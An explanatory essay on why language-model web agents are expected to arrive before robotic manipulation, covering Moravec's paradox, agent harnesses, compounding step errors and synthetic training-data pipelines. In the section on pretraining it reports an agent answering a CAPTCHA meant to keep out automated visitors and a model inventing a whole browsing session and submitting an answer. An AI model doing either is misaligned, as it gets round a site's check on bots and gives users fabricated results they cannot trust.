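# Why language-model web agents are expected to arrive before robotic manipulation

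## The two skills, and the claim that one comes first

A web agent is a program that operates websites on a person's behalf. It runs a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in a loop. The model reads a web page, chooses an action such as a click, reads the result and continues until the task ends. A computer-use agent works the same way on a whole desktop, including the browser. Robotic manipulation is a robot's handling of objects, which includes grasping, pouring, folding and assembling. Many researchers expect web agents to become competent, and then common, well before robots can handle objects in ordinary homes and workplaces.

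### Buying a kettle, filling a kettle

Suppose someone asks a web agent to order a new kettle for under £40, to arrive by Friday. The agent searches a shop's website, reads the results, and has to notice that the cheapest item is a spare lid. It opens a product page, checks the kettle's capacity and delivery date, adds it to the basket and completes the checkout. The agent receives only text and images, and it can only click, type, scroll or go back.

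The job is harder than it sounds because every shop works differently. *Computer Use* (2025), an essay by a web-agent researcher at Ohio State University, uses checkouts as an example. Some shops ask for a login, then an address, then a shipping method, then payment, while others take payment first and offer an account afterwards. Some reject a bad postal code at once, and others only when the customer submits the form. The agent also doesn't know things the owner knows without thinking, such as which brands she trusts and when she would settle for a cheaper one. She could write all that down, but doing so would take as much effort as buying the kettle herself.

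Once the kettle has arrived, a robot has to fill it in a kitchen that was not in its training data. It has to find the kettle and the tap, work out how the lid opens, carry the kettle over, run the water, turn it off in time and put the kettle down. In *The Universal Robot*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1991) wrote that a robot entering a new room needs a vast stock of knowledge that its sensors cannot supply, including what kitchen counters probably hold and how much force it takes to turn a faucet knob.

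Even the first grasp has several parts. In an interview in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, explained that to pick up a drinking glass, a robot must perceive exactly where the glass is, bring its fingertips to that spot, and close them in a way that suits the object. If the robot is holding a kettle as it fills, each litre of water adds a kilogram and shifts the balance. The same motion also doesn't always give the same result. Popular Science's *Why advanced robots still struggle with simple tasks* describes a demonstration of Goldberg's in which a robot repeatedly pushed a bottle across a table with the same force, but the bottle ended up in slightly different places because of the table's microscopic texture.

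The expected order concerns robots that can cope with unfamiliar places and objects, meaning ones that nobody has prepared for them. Robots were handling objects commercially long before web agents existed. In 1991, Moravec listed spray painting, spot welding and electronics assembly among their jobs. But those robots worked in factories, where engineers decide in advance where everything will be.

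The claim also concerns hands more than legs. Fortune (2026) explained in an article on the robotics company Skild that a robot doing a backflip has to control only its own body in free space, while a robot picking up a glass has to keep correcting its movement by sight. The chief executive of another robotics company told the newsletter Understanding AI (2026) that dancing is simpler because "the floor doesn't do anything."

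### How both kinds of system learn

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, and nowadays usually images too. In pretraining, the first and largest phase of its training, the network is given an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and predicts what comes next in each passage. After every prediction, the training procedure slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the correct continuation more probable. To continue "Your basket is empty. Continue…" with "shopping", the network must have learned something about online shops, though nobody set out to teach it about them. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and use tools.

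An agent is a model in a loop with something it can act on, such as a browser or a robot arm. The loop can fail in mundane ways. *Mind Children* (Moravec, 1988) describes a cup-fetching robot that came to a closed door and repeated "knock knock" until somebody let it in.

A trajectory is the record of one attempt at a task, written as a sequence τ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₙ, aₙ). Each o is an observation, such as a web page or a camera image, and each a is the action that followed it, such as a click or a movement of the wrist. The agent's behaviour is a set of probabilities π(aₜ | hₜ), each giving the chance that it takes action aₜ given the history hₜ of everything it has observed and done so far.

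There are two main ways to improve those probabilities. The first, imitation learning, trains the model to reproduce the actions in recorded trajectories by raising the sum of log π(aₜ | hₜ) over the recorded steps. This requires that somebody or something has already done the task. For robots, that usually means teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely while a computer records its motions. Understanding AI reports that when the company Physical Intelligence wanted a robot to turn a sock inside out, its researchers trained a model on 176 successful examples, about eight hours of data.

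Reinforcement learning lets the model act and rewards the attempts that succeed. It raises the average of R(τ) over trajectories that the model itself produces, where R is often 1 for success and 0 for failure. This requires a verifier, a program or model that decides whether an attempt achieved the task. For the kettle order, a verifier could check the item, price and address in a practice shop's database. The method also needs many attempts, including at least an occasional success, because a model that always fails never learns which actions were good.

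Moravec described something similar for robots. His imagined machine bangs its elbow while chopping beef for a Stroganoff, and a "pain" program lowers the weight on whatever it has just done. Over many dinners, it shifts to using the other hand. He then proposed letting a later robot practise in a simulation, which would avoid damaging a real cabinet. But someone would have to build a simulator accurate enough for the lessons to hold in the real kitchen, which he thought would take "a large community of patient researchers".

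A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems with each other or with people. Well-known benchmarks for web and desktop agents include WebArena and OSWorld. A benchmark score is the share of tasks a system completed under the test conditions, and the system may do better or worse on people's actual errands.

### Moravec's paradox

People who expect web agents first often appeal to Moravec's paradox. In *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and mobility. The popular version is that what people find hard is easy for machines, and vice versa.

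Moravec, who had seen the contrast firsthand, recounts that by 1965 programs were proving theorems and solving calculus problems about as well as college freshmen. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers, and the best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table. By 1991, Carnegie Mellon had two computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but someone had to type in the moves. A machine that could find and move the pieces was still complicated and unreliable.

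He argued that evolution explains this. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has had time to organise large parts of the brain around those skills. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old. On this account, people are superb at picking things up and, in absolute terms, poor at reasoning, but they misjudge both skills because everyone around them has the same abilities.

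This is partly right, but Ege Erdil, then a researcher at the forecasting organisation Epoch AI, pointed out that age alone does not explain it. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) offers basic communication as a counterexample, because it is an old skill and yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He adds a second condition, that being better at the skill must have brought a large advantage in survival or reproduction.

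Erdil estimates that the brain's connections hold about 100 terabytes of information and the human genome about 400 megabytes, so the genome is too small to specify how to grasp a cup. It can encode the body, some instincts and a good procedure for learning, which each person uses to learn to grasp from very little data by machine-learning standards. An AI system without that procedure can make up for it with more data, if the data exists. Erdil therefore expects machines to master a skill early when evolution did little to optimise it and a model can train on far more examples than any human sees. Language meets both conditions, unlike dexterous work, which meets neither. He calls this picture speculative, which seems fair, but it gives a more useful prediction than the slogan.

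The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan would discard Moravec's paradox altogether. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he argues that nobody has ever tested it. A test would need a sample of tasks, each with a measure of its difficulty for people and for machines. Many tasks are easy for both (tic-tac-toe, judging how bright an image is) or hard for both (predicting stock prices, reading undeciphered scripts). AI researchers leave these out because they find them boring or hopeless, so the remaining tasks will show a negative correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for machines, whether or not one exists across all tasks. He also points to computer vision, which was a standard example of a skill beyond machines until deep learning sharply improved object recognition around 2012. The main ideas behind that breakthrough largely predated Moravec's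 book.

Narayanan's objection works against the paradox as a general law. A claim about two particular skills can survive without that law if there are separate reasons for it. Those reasons are needed anyway, because the paradox does not put the two kettle tasks in the expected order. Buying a kettle online is also easy for people, so if "easy for people" meant "hard for machines", both skills should arrive late, and nothing would follow about which arrives later. *Computer Use* makes the same complaint in its subtitle, "Modern Moravec's Paradox". In 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, while agents still struggled with ordinary websites.

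### The argument in five premises

The idea that information work would go first is itself quite old. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, suggested that computers might soon automate most informational needs and leave construction, repair, cleaning and transport in human hands. *Computer Use*, for all its complaints about websites, also expects human-level competence on a computer long before human-level robots. The reasons that people give for this order come down to five premises:

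1. Pretraining already contains knowledge of the web. A model has met shops, forms and return policies in its training text before it makes its first click, and no comparable text conveys the feel of a stiff kettle lid.
2. Developers can generate browsing data cheaply. A model or program can produce synthetic trajectories with no person doing the task, while robots have nothing like the 100,000 years' worth of reading that Goldberg estimates language models train on.
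3. Agents can repeat their attempts cheaply, and programs can check the results. A copy of a website goes back to its starting state on command, whereas physical systems in the real world have no reset command, as *When Bits Hit Atoms*, an essay on AI in the physical world, points out.
4. Nobody has to build hardware. A web agent runs on computers that people already own, and a robot needs arms, hands and batteries, all of which wear out.
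5. A user can undo most single errors online. She can empty a basket or send back the wrong kettle, but she cannot un-spill a litre of water from a toaster.

These premises are supposed to imply that web agents will arrive before general robotic manipulation. Each premise compares the two fields, so it can be true to a greater or lesser degree, and the conclusion could still hold if one or two of them were false. The premises don't cover whether shops will allow agents on their sites or whether customers will trust agents with a bank card.

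### Three meanings of "arrive"

A skill has arrived in the weakest sense once a system has demonstrated it a single time without a person steering. Tesla's Optimus robots, which served drinks at a company event in October 2024, probably don't meet this standard, since Understanding AI concludes that human operators were apparently controlling them remotely. The demonstration also has to be of the skill being compared. Here, the robot has to fill the kettle in a kitchen that is new to it, and the agent has to complete an order on a shop's real website. If picking up any object counted, manipulation arrived with those blocks in the early 1970s, before the web existed.

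A stricter sense is human-level performance on a benchmark, which means the system completes at least as large a share of a fixed set of tasks as people do under the same conditions. Those conditions are easier to arrange for websites than for kitchens, because a researcher can give every agent an identical copy of an online shop, but two real tables will differ in ways that change a bottle's position.

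The strictest sense is routine paid use, in which customers rely on the system every week for ordinary work without the developer's staff steering it. An average score can mislead here. *Computer Use* estimates that many uses of an unsupervised agent need it to finish the whole task correctly at least 95 percent of the time. Robots have historically taken a long time to go from demonstration to sale. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, quoted by Understanding AI, wrote in 2024 that he had rarely seen a new technology go from a laboratory demonstration into a deployed robot in under ten years. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a writer on robotics recalls watching a small sidewalk robot deliver lunches on a university campus and writing that such machines seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later, he used it as his example of how much longer physical products take than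 software.

Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* make a similar distinction for technology in general. They separate new methods from the products that companies build on them, and both from the slower process of people adopting the products and adapting to them.

A system can satisfy these senses out of order. Understanding AI describes a robot in a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse that takes boxes off a shelf and drops them into a chute, at about 40 seconds a box. It is nowhere near human level, but it is already in use because the job requires only one simple motion and its makers train it on each new item. A web agent could instead reach a human-level score and have few customers. The premises about data and practice mostly affect how soon a system can do the task at all. Hardware and the cost of mistakes matter more once someone has to pay for the system.

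## How a language model carries out a task on a website

A language model can only write text, not move a mouse, so a web agent also needs an ordinary program called a harness. The harness shows the model the page and carries out the action the model writes.

### One cycle of the loop

MolmoWeb, a small web agent from the Allen Institute for AI, uses a simple form of the loop. At each step, the model receives the user's instruction, a screenshot of the visible part of the page, the page's title and address, and its last ten actions (Gupta, Wolters et al., *MolmoWeb*, 2026). It then writes a short thought and one action. On a page of search results for kettles, the thought might be "The first result is a spare lid, so I should open the second", and the action might be `mouse_click(41.5, 62.0)`, which means a click 41.5 percent of the way across the screen and 62 percent of the way down. The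 harness converts these percentages to pixels, clicks there, and gives the model a new screenshot.

The model learns what its click did only from the next view of the page. If nothing seems to have changed, the model has to work out whether the click missed, the page is still loading, or the click had an effect that the page doesn't show.

Earlier thoughts stay in the history, so the model can use them as notes. Gupta and colleagues saw MolmoWeb keep a running list of headlines as it scrolled through a news site, though it didn't do this reliably. At other times the model didn't carry out its full plan. It would plan to type some text and press Enter, but then only press Enter.

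MolmoWeb has thirteen actions. It can go to an address, click, drag, scroll the page or one part of it, hover, type, press a key, go back, open a tab, switch tabs, wait, and send the user a message. People operate websites with little more than this, so the same actions work on almost any site. However, tasks take many steps. To do a single search, for example, MolmoWeb uses three actions to click on the search box, type the query and press Enter.

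### Reading a page as text or as a picture

A harness can show the model a page in several forms. One is HTML, the code from which the browser builds the page. HTML contains a great deal that has nothing to do with the task. Vardanyan (2025), in *Building Browser Agents*, gives the example of one text box on a form that takes up more than 100 lines of it. The accessibility tree, a summary that browsers produce for blind people's screen readers, describes the same box in two lines. For a page of kettles, part of the tree might look like this:

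```
[38] textbox "Search products"
[52] link "Replacement kettle lid, £6.99"
[57] link "1.7-litre electric kettle, £32.00"
```

To open the kettle's page, the model writes `click(57)`, and the harness looks up element 57. This step, called grounding, turns an intended action into a particular element or point on the screen. With a text format, the model mostly has to copy the right number.

A shorter description of the page isn't always better, though. In *Read More, Think More*, Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026) gave a range of models 330 office tasks, such as sorting lists and ordering items, and varied how the models saw the pages. The accessibility tree took about 6,700 tokens per step (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the HTML took about 56,700. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 completed 73 percent of the tasks with HTML and 56 percent with the tree. The much smaller gpt-oss-20b did better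 with the tree, completing 46 percent of the tasks compared with 28 percent with HTML. The HTML in this test included layout information, such as which elements lie on top of others, and with it the stronger models made fewer attempts to click on covered elements. Given the longer text, the small model tried to click on elements that didn't exist.

Both text formats depend on how the site's developers wrote the page. Vardanyan found unlabelled buttons even in well-known form builders, and *Region4Web* (2026) notes that a tree provides weaker cues when a page draws its contents as one large graphic. Screenshots avoid this problem. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark that spans phones, desktops and websites, uses screenshots in its main test because they can be taken of any application.

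Some facts are also easy to see in a picture of the page but hard to find in its text. Dhruv Batra, who develops a browsing agent called Navigator, gives an example in a talk covered by AI Engineer's *Computer-use models will agentify the web, not APIs* (2026). A shop lists several sizes of a metal cube in a dropdown menu and greys out the sizes that have sold out. A person can see at once which one is available, but the menu's text contains only the product names, and a separate script greys out the sold-out sizes.

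Screenshots make grounding harder because the model has to point at an exact spot. Vardanyan reports that in October 2025 OpenAI's Atlas browser, which seemed to work from screenshots, sometimes needed several minutes to pick a date from a calendar whose cells were 24 pixels wide. Some harnesses draw a numbered label on every clickable element so that the model can answer "click 5", but on a calendar the labels overlap and become unreadable.

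A click can miss because of a fault in the software around the model. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes an agent whose clicks all landed at three quarters of the intended distance from the top left corner of the screen. The software had shrunk each screenshot before the model received it, and the harness applied the model's coordinates to the full-size page. A click meant for a button 1,000 pixels from the left edge therefore landed at 750, even though the model had been accurate to within a few pixels. Correcting this and other faults in the harness raised the agent's score in a competition from 31 to 57 out of 100 without changing the model.

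It is hard to isolate how much an agent loses by working from pictures. MolmoWeb, which works from pictures, learned largely from the recorded attempts of an agent that read accessibility trees, and it scored between 7 and 14 points lower than that agent on four benchmarks. But the tree-reading agent also ran on a much larger model, so the format may explain only part of the gap.

### Twelve steps to a kettle

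Take the kettle order again, at a shop that already has the user's address and card details. If the agent can type and press Enter in one action, the order takes about twelve steps:

1. Go to the shop's address. A cookie banner covers the page.
2. Click "Reject all" to close the banner.
3. Type "electric kettle" in the search box and press Enter.
4. Set the maximum price to £40.
5. Scroll through the results, past the spare lid.
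6. Click on a suitable kettle.
7. Scroll down to check its capacity and delivery date.
8. Click "Add to basket". An offer of an extended warranty pops up.
9. Click "No, thanks".
10. Click "Checkout", and sign in again if the session has expired.
11. Choose a delivery option that arrives by Friday.
12. Check the total and click "Place order".

*BrowserArena* (2025) collected people's comments on agents' individual steps on live websites and identified three prominent failures, one of which was closing pop-up banners like those at steps 2 and 9. An agent that reads the page as text may not detect that a banner is covering the search box, and so may keep clicking on the box underneath.

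The price filter at step 4 can fail without warning. Browsers draw some dropdown menus outside the page, so the open menu never appears in the screenshot. Han's agent clicked one such menu nine times and gave up. *DeepShop* (2025), a benchmark for shopping agents, also records an agent failing to apply a price filter. It is worse if the agent proceeds as if the filter had worked and compares kettles at every price.

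If a session expires at step 10, the website at least shows a login page. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests agents that call software services directly instead of clicking, and some of its tasks require the agent to renew its login partway through. Nineteen models passed 81 percent of these tasks, compared with 91 percent of the tasks that mainly required carrying information from one call to the next. The gap is smaller if tasks that no model passed are excluded, with pass rates of 86 and 93 percent.

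At step 11, the model's input still includes the instruction to deliver by Friday, but the agent has spent ten steps on other things and nothing on the page mentions the deadline. The shop may have preselected free delivery on Monday, and it will accept that order without showing an error. Friday delivery may cost £5 extra, which would take a £37 kettle over the limit. *ASIWorld* (2026), which tested agents in a simulated survival world, found a similar weakness. Most of the agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, but they lost track of details when no error prompted them.

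*OpenWebRL* (2026) gives a rough idea of how common each problem is, based on a reading of 100 failed attempts on live websites. In 51, the site had blocked the agent or failed to load properly. Another 27 came from limits in the model's reasoning or knowledge, often on shopping tasks where it met most of the requirements but overlooked one. Only 13 came from misplaced clicks and similar slips. *HarnessX* (2026) suggests that the mix changes as agents improve. In a simulated shop, the agent at first failed mostly by endlessly searching and paging through results. Once the harness had reduced those failures, the agent failed mainly by choosing the wrong product.

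### How small errors add up

If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p, and the task needs all of them, then

P(success) = pⁿ

An agent that gets 99 percent of its steps right completes the 12-step kettle order 89 percent of the time, since 0.99¹² ≈ 0.89. At 95 percent per step, it completes the order 54 percent of the time. Even at 99 percent per step, it completes a 250-step task only 8 percent of the time. *Computer Use* estimates that many unsupervised uses need a 95 percent success rate. To complete the kettle order that often, an agent can make no more than about one error in 235 steps.

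The formula treats every error as fatal, and real agents can repair some of theirs. Suppose the agent notices and fixes a failed step with probability r. The effective success rate per step becomes

p′ = p + (1 − p)r

With p = 0.95 and r = 0.8, p′ is 0.99, and the agent completes the order 89 percent of the time, up from 54 percent. This is still a simplification, because repairs take extra steps that can also fail. The steps are also no longer independent, because the agent's next action depends on whether the last one went wrong.

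Errors also cluster, so they are not independent. An agent might make no mistakes in nine shops out of ten but get only half its steps right in the tenth. Across all the shops, it would get 95 percent of steps right. The formula predicts that it would complete 54 percent of twelve-step orders, but it would actually complete about 90 percent, because nearly all its errors would occur in orders that other errors would have caused to fail anyway.

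*APIFlow-Bench* tested this directly by giving models single subtasks and then chains of up to 20 of them. GPT-5.5 passed about 95 percent of the single subtasks. If success on each subtask were independent, it would pass about 35 percent of the longest chains, but it passed 73 percent. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, which doesn't recheck every intermediate step. The paper also suggests that a model that handles the early part of a chain tends to handle the rest.

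*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, suggests that success on long tasks falls faster than a constant error rate would predict, because agents rarely detect and undo early errors. But if each step succeeds with probability p and the agent can't repair any errors, its success rate over n steps is pⁿ, which is what a constant error rate predicts. For success to fall faster than that, later steps must be harder than early ones. This is plausible, since the history gets longer and a wrong belief can cause errors in the steps that rely on it.

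How often agents repair their errors is less clear. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72 percent of the runs, evidence against the error was in the record before the failure, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. These figures show that agents missed many chances to repair errors, but they can't give the value of r because a sample of failed runs leaves out every run that a repair saved.

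Trying again often doesn't help, because the same model looking at the same page tends to make the same choice. MolmoWeb sometimes got stuck clicking the same spot. When Gupta and colleagues let it choose actions with some randomness instead of always taking the most probable one, its score on one benchmark rose from 61 to about 68 percent.

The agent can undo almost everything in the kettle order until it clicks "Place order". After that, correcting a mistake requires a cancellation or a return, so the check just before that click is the most important one.

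### What pretraining supplies

The model learned much of what it needs for the kettle order from its training text, such as that items go into a basket before checkout and that a "replacement lid" is not a kettle. The text also includes help pages and how-to guides that describe these procedures step by step.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, tested whether this knowledge extends to the effects of a click. Before each step, their system asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to describe what would happen after each of several possible actions. The model then scored the predicted results, and the system took the action with the best score. When the task was to buy the cheapest 512-gigabyte disk, the model predicted that clicking on "Electronics" would reveal a category for computers and accessories, and the system clicked it. Adding these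 predictions raised the success rate from 26 to 37 percent on 100 tasks on real websites. The gain seems to have depended on the knowledge behind the predictions, not just on the extra time spent on each decision, because it disappeared on two of the three benchmarks when a much smaller model made the predictions.

A language model can't learn from pretraining what today's price is or whether its last click worked. Pretraining also isn't enough to make a model good at finding where to click, so Gupta and colleagues added more than seven million training examples that pair a description of an element with the place to click.

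Background knowledge can even mislead a model, which may rely on it instead of looking at the page. An early version of Han's agent ran into a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated visitors, and answered the question from memory. On another task, the model invented an entire browsing session in a single reply, including the website's responses, and submitted an answer at the first step. So the first premise, that pretraining already contains knowledge of the web, holds for what shops are generally like, but the agent still has to find out what is happening in the particular shop it is using.

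### Typed actions instead of clicks

Jiang, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose replacing most of an agent's clicking with typed actions offered by websites, which they call "web verbs". A typed action is a function with named inputs and a structured result. For example, a shop might offer `search_products(query, max_price)`, which returns a list of products with prices and delivery dates. Other functions might fill the basket, choose a delivery option and place the order. Each function could connect to the shop's own computers or run a script that clicks through the ordinary website.

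This would cut the kettle order from twelve steps to about four. If each step succeeds 95 percent of the time, the chance of completing the order would rise from 54 to 81 percent with no improvement in the model. The agent could also write the user's conditions into a short program that rejects any kettle that costs over £40 or would arrive after Friday, which makes the agent much less likely to fail to apply them.

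Jiang and colleagues illustrate the difference with the task of furnishing a home on a $1,000 budget, choosing one of three candidates in each of seven categories to get the best overall ratings. An agent that clicked through the shop picked items one at a time until it went over budget, and left some categories empty. An agent with typed actions wrote a loop that tried all 2,187 combinations. They also report that their prototype completed all of more than 100 complex tasks. That is encouraging, but they built the typed actions themselves for just over ten websites, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the approach would work on other sites.

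Batra replies that most of the web will never offer such an interface. He supports using one where it exists, and thinks it absurd to click through a flight-search page when a program can query the same data directly. But he estimates that there are roughly 200 million active websites, and many of their owners have neither the staff nor a reason to build anything for agents. One restaurant in his talk publishes its menu as a gallery of blurry photographs. A school district posts its purchasing notices as scanned documents, and another releases them only in response to a formal request. Batra has an interest in this conclusion because he sells an agent that works from screenshots, but his examples are convincing.

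Jiang and colleagues say that outsiders could write typed actions for sites whose owners do nothing, much as people write browser extensions, and that an agent could fall back on clicking where no typed actions exist. Batra's own agent also mixes the two approaches. It can fill in several boxes of a form at once by running code, and then checks the result in a screenshot.

The remaining disagreement is about how much of the web will be covered by typed actions, which depends partly on maintenance. When a shop redesigns its checkout, somebody has to fix the script behind the checkout action, and somebody probably will if the shop is large and has many customers. But if a restaurant posts its menu as photographs, a diner who asks about gluten-free dishes will still need an agent that can read them.

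## How synthetic browsing trajectories are made, and what models learn from them

Knowing what shops are like doesn't teach a model to use one. To learn that, it needs trajectories, which at first came from people. Mind2Web, an early and widely used collection, appeared in 2023. Crowdworkers carried out its 2,350 tasks on 137 websites, in about seven steps each. Trabucco, Sigurdsson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Internet-Scale Training for Agents* that Common Crawl, which archives public web pages, lists more than 300 million sites. Mind2Web covered about one in two million of them.

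Collecting browsing trajectories from people is harder to organise than to pay for. *Explorer* (Pahuja, Lu and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of a human trajectory from Mind2Web at $0.85, compared with $0.28 for one generated by its own software. Even at the human price, a set as large as Explorer's (94,000 trajectories) would cost about $80,000, which a large AI company could easily pay. But to collect 36,000 human demonstrations for MolmoWeb, Gupta and colleagues had to build a browser extension to record them and bring in a company to manage the workers. After each action, the workers had to wait for the page to load and for the extension to take a screenshot, and they got a warning if they went too fast. Explorer's software, by contrast, made 175,000 attempts in 50 hours by running 60 processes at once.

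Most pipelines for synthetic trajectories work in the same way. A language model proposes a task for a website, such as "find an electric kettle under £40 and add it to the basket". An agent attempts the task while the harness records every page and action. A verifier decides whether the attempt succeeded. The developers discard the failures and train another model on the rest. The model that makes the attempts is the teacher, and the model that learns from them, usually a much smaller one, is the student. Training raises

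Σ v(τ) · Σ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

where the first sum runs over all attempts, the second runs over the steps of each attempt, and v(τ) is 1 if the verifier accepted the attempt and 0 if it didn't. This is ordinary imitation learning, except that no person has checked most of the examples.

### Proposing a task that is possible

Trabucco and colleagues' pipeline, InSTA, generates tasks from website addresses alone. Given an address, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B either writes a task for the site or rejects the site as unsafe or unsuitable. On 16 GPUs, it worked through the million highest-ranked sites in Common Crawl in 14 hours, rejected 85 percent of them, and wrote tasks for the remaining 150,000.

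Trabucco and colleagues asked human workers to attempt such tasks on 100 sites to find out whether they were possible. The workers reported completing 75 percent of Llama's tasks, 89 percent of those from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and only 54 percent of those written by human annotators. On popular sites the annotators did as well as the models, but on obscure ones only about 40 percent of their tasks were possible. The models had probably learned something about many of these sites in pretraining. They may also have produced safer tasks, such as "find a recipe", which is possible on any cooking site. The test didn't measure whether the tasks were difficult or useful.

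A model that reads the page before proposing a task has less need to guess what the site offers. In *BrowserForge*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) had a model read each page, write three candidate tasks and choose the one that seemed most achievable. Explorer goes further and revises the task after every action. In one example, the agent starts on Amazon with the vague goal of finding today's deals. It sees the discounts on offer and narrows the goal to an item with at least 30 percent off. After it clicks on a Wi-Fi router, the goal becomes buying that router. At the end, a model reads the whole record and writes the instruction that the student model will see. Revising the task along the way makes the agent much less likely to spend time looking for a product the shop doesn't sell.

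Revising the task can create a new mismatch between the instruction and what the agent did. When Pahuja and colleagues examined failed Explorer trajectories, one of the two most common faults was a final instruction with conditions that the agent had never tried to meet. The other was an action that didn't match the agent's own description of it. Wang, Hao and Yang (2026) argue in *SynWeaver* that SynthAgent, an earlier pipeline that revises the task during the attempt and cleans up the trajectory afterwards, can turn the instruction into a list of steps that no customer would write. A student model trained on such instructions could learn to follow directions without learning to find a product by itself. Gupta and colleagues address this by writing many of their tasks at several levels of detail, from a list of steps to a bare request such as "Find Lavazza coffee for pickup at walgreens",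 and choosing among the versions at random during training.

Several pipelines also avoid logins and payments. Explorer's agents stop when they meet either one, and BrowserForge excludes tasks that would require an account or a payment. These limits are sensible because they prevent the data generator from placing real orders, but they leave the student with many examples of searching and filtering and very few of the steps after "Checkout", where mistakes are hardest to undo.

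### Attempts that wander or get blocked

The teacher and student can receive the page in different forms. MolmoWeb's main teacher, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, read the accessibility tree, so the harness took a screenshot at each step and converted the chosen element into a point on the screen for the student to predict. Because the teacher chose elements rather than screen coordinates, its trajectories contain few missed clicks.

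A synthetic trajectory can reach its goal by a roundabout route. *AutoSurfer* (Faisal, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that explores a site page by page, opens its menus, and combines the actions it discovers into longer tasks. On a copy of a Reddit-style forum, the pipeline produced a trajectory for viewing the comments on a post that searched for the post, edited it, commented on it, replied to a comment and finally read the page. Only the search and the reading were necessary. An agent then repeated the task with the original trajectory as a hint and left out the unnecessary steps.

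This second pass seems to matter a great deal. A student trained on the raw exploration completed three of the forum tasks (11.5 percent), and one trained on the refined trajectories completed nine (34.6 percent), though the test had only 26 tasks. The exploration records also contained no scrolling, so the first student lacked a basic skill in addition to learning unnecessary detours.

Other pipelines are designed to stop the wandering as it happens. For part of MolmoWeb's data, one model set a small goal, a second carried it out, and a third checked the latest screenshots to see whether the goal had been met. If the second model took more than five steps, the first set a new goal. Together, the three models completed 78.5 percent of the tasks on WebVoyager, a benchmark on live websites, compared with 74.4 percent for the Gemini agent alone. Gupta and colleagues also produced 16,000 trajectories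 in which a simple program followed a preset route of links through a site. A language model wrote the instruction afterwards, so the tasks were guaranteed to be possible, but they involved little more than clicking and scrolling.

Some attempts fail because the site blocks the agent. Tang and colleagues tested each address from their own machines before using it, because a site that opens normally for a person may block a data centre. InSTA discards any trajectory in which the agent met a CAPTCHA, a server error or a block. These filters remove useless examples, but they also bias the training data towards sites that allow automated visitors. Blocking also limits testing. Pahuja and colleagues could use only 83 of the 104 tasks in one live benchmark, because the sites for the rest weren't consistently accessible.

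### Verifiers that let failures through

Pahuja and colleagues checked 100 of Explorer's attempts by hand and found that the verifier agreed with them on 81. It rejected 5 real successes and accepted 14 failures, so about a quarter of the 53 attempts it accepted were failures. If that sample is typical, about 25,000 of Explorer's 94,000 "successful" trajectories are failures, and each real success cost about $0.38.

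The proportion of bad examples also depends on how hard the tasks are. Suppose a share s of all attempts succeed, and the verifier accepts a success with probability a and a failure with probability b. Then the share of accepted trajectories that are real successes is

q = sa / (sa + (1 − s)b)

In Explorer's sample, s = 0.44, a ≈ 0.89 and b = 0.25, which gives q ≈ 0.74. If the same verifier judged harder tasks, on which the agent succeeded only 10 percent of the time, q would fall to 0.28 and most of the training examples would be failures. A verifier that is good enough for easy tasks can therefore be too unreliable for hard ones, where a student model has the most to learn.

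Stricter verification helps, but it leaves much less data. InSTA's verifier estimates the probability that an attempt succeeded, and Trabucco and colleagues kept only attempts with a probability of 1. In their human-checked sample, 87 percent of such attempts had actually succeeded. Llama's agents met this standard on 16.7 percent of the 150,000 tasks, or about 25,000. Further filters removed trajectories that were very short, were blocked, or had less than a probability of 1 of being on the right track. That left 7,463 trajectories, about one for every 20 tasks.

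A verifier's accuracy also depends on what it is shown. BrowserForge's verifier receives the task and the last three screenshots. If the task was to find the cheapest kettle, those screenshots might show a kettle in the basket but not the cheaper ones the agent scrolled past earlier.

Even an imperfect verifier is much better than none, as Tang and colleagues found when they trained the same small model on differently filtered versions of their data. They tested it on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on live websites:

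| Training data | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None (the model before this training) | 25.7% |
| All attempts, unfiltered | 24.0% |
| Attempts that ended properly | 27.0% |
| Attempts that the verifier accepted | 29.0% |
| Both filters | 31.0% |
| Both filters, with the reasoning rewritten | 33.3% |

With only 300 tasks, chance could easily account for differences of three or four points, so the order of the middle rows is uncertain. The gap between the full pipeline and the teacher's unfiltered data, which brought no improvement, is harder to attribute to chance.

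### Comparing the pipelines by size

The published totals are hard to compare because they count trajectories at different stages. BrowserForge counts 203,238 trajectories before filtering, while Explorer counts 94,000 after it. Only about 30 percent of BrowserForge's recorded steps survived filtering, and Tang and colleagues trained on a sample of 200,000 steps, which they list as about 20,000 trajectories. Pahuja and colleagues trained on only about 30,000 of Explorer's trajectories.

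FaraGen, the pipeline behind Microsoft's Fara-7B agent, produced the largest set of accepted trajectories among these projects. Faisal and colleagues report 145,000 trajectories over 70,000 domains, made by using models to propose tasks from a list of web addresses, solve them and verify the results. Gupta and colleagues note that this data is not public.

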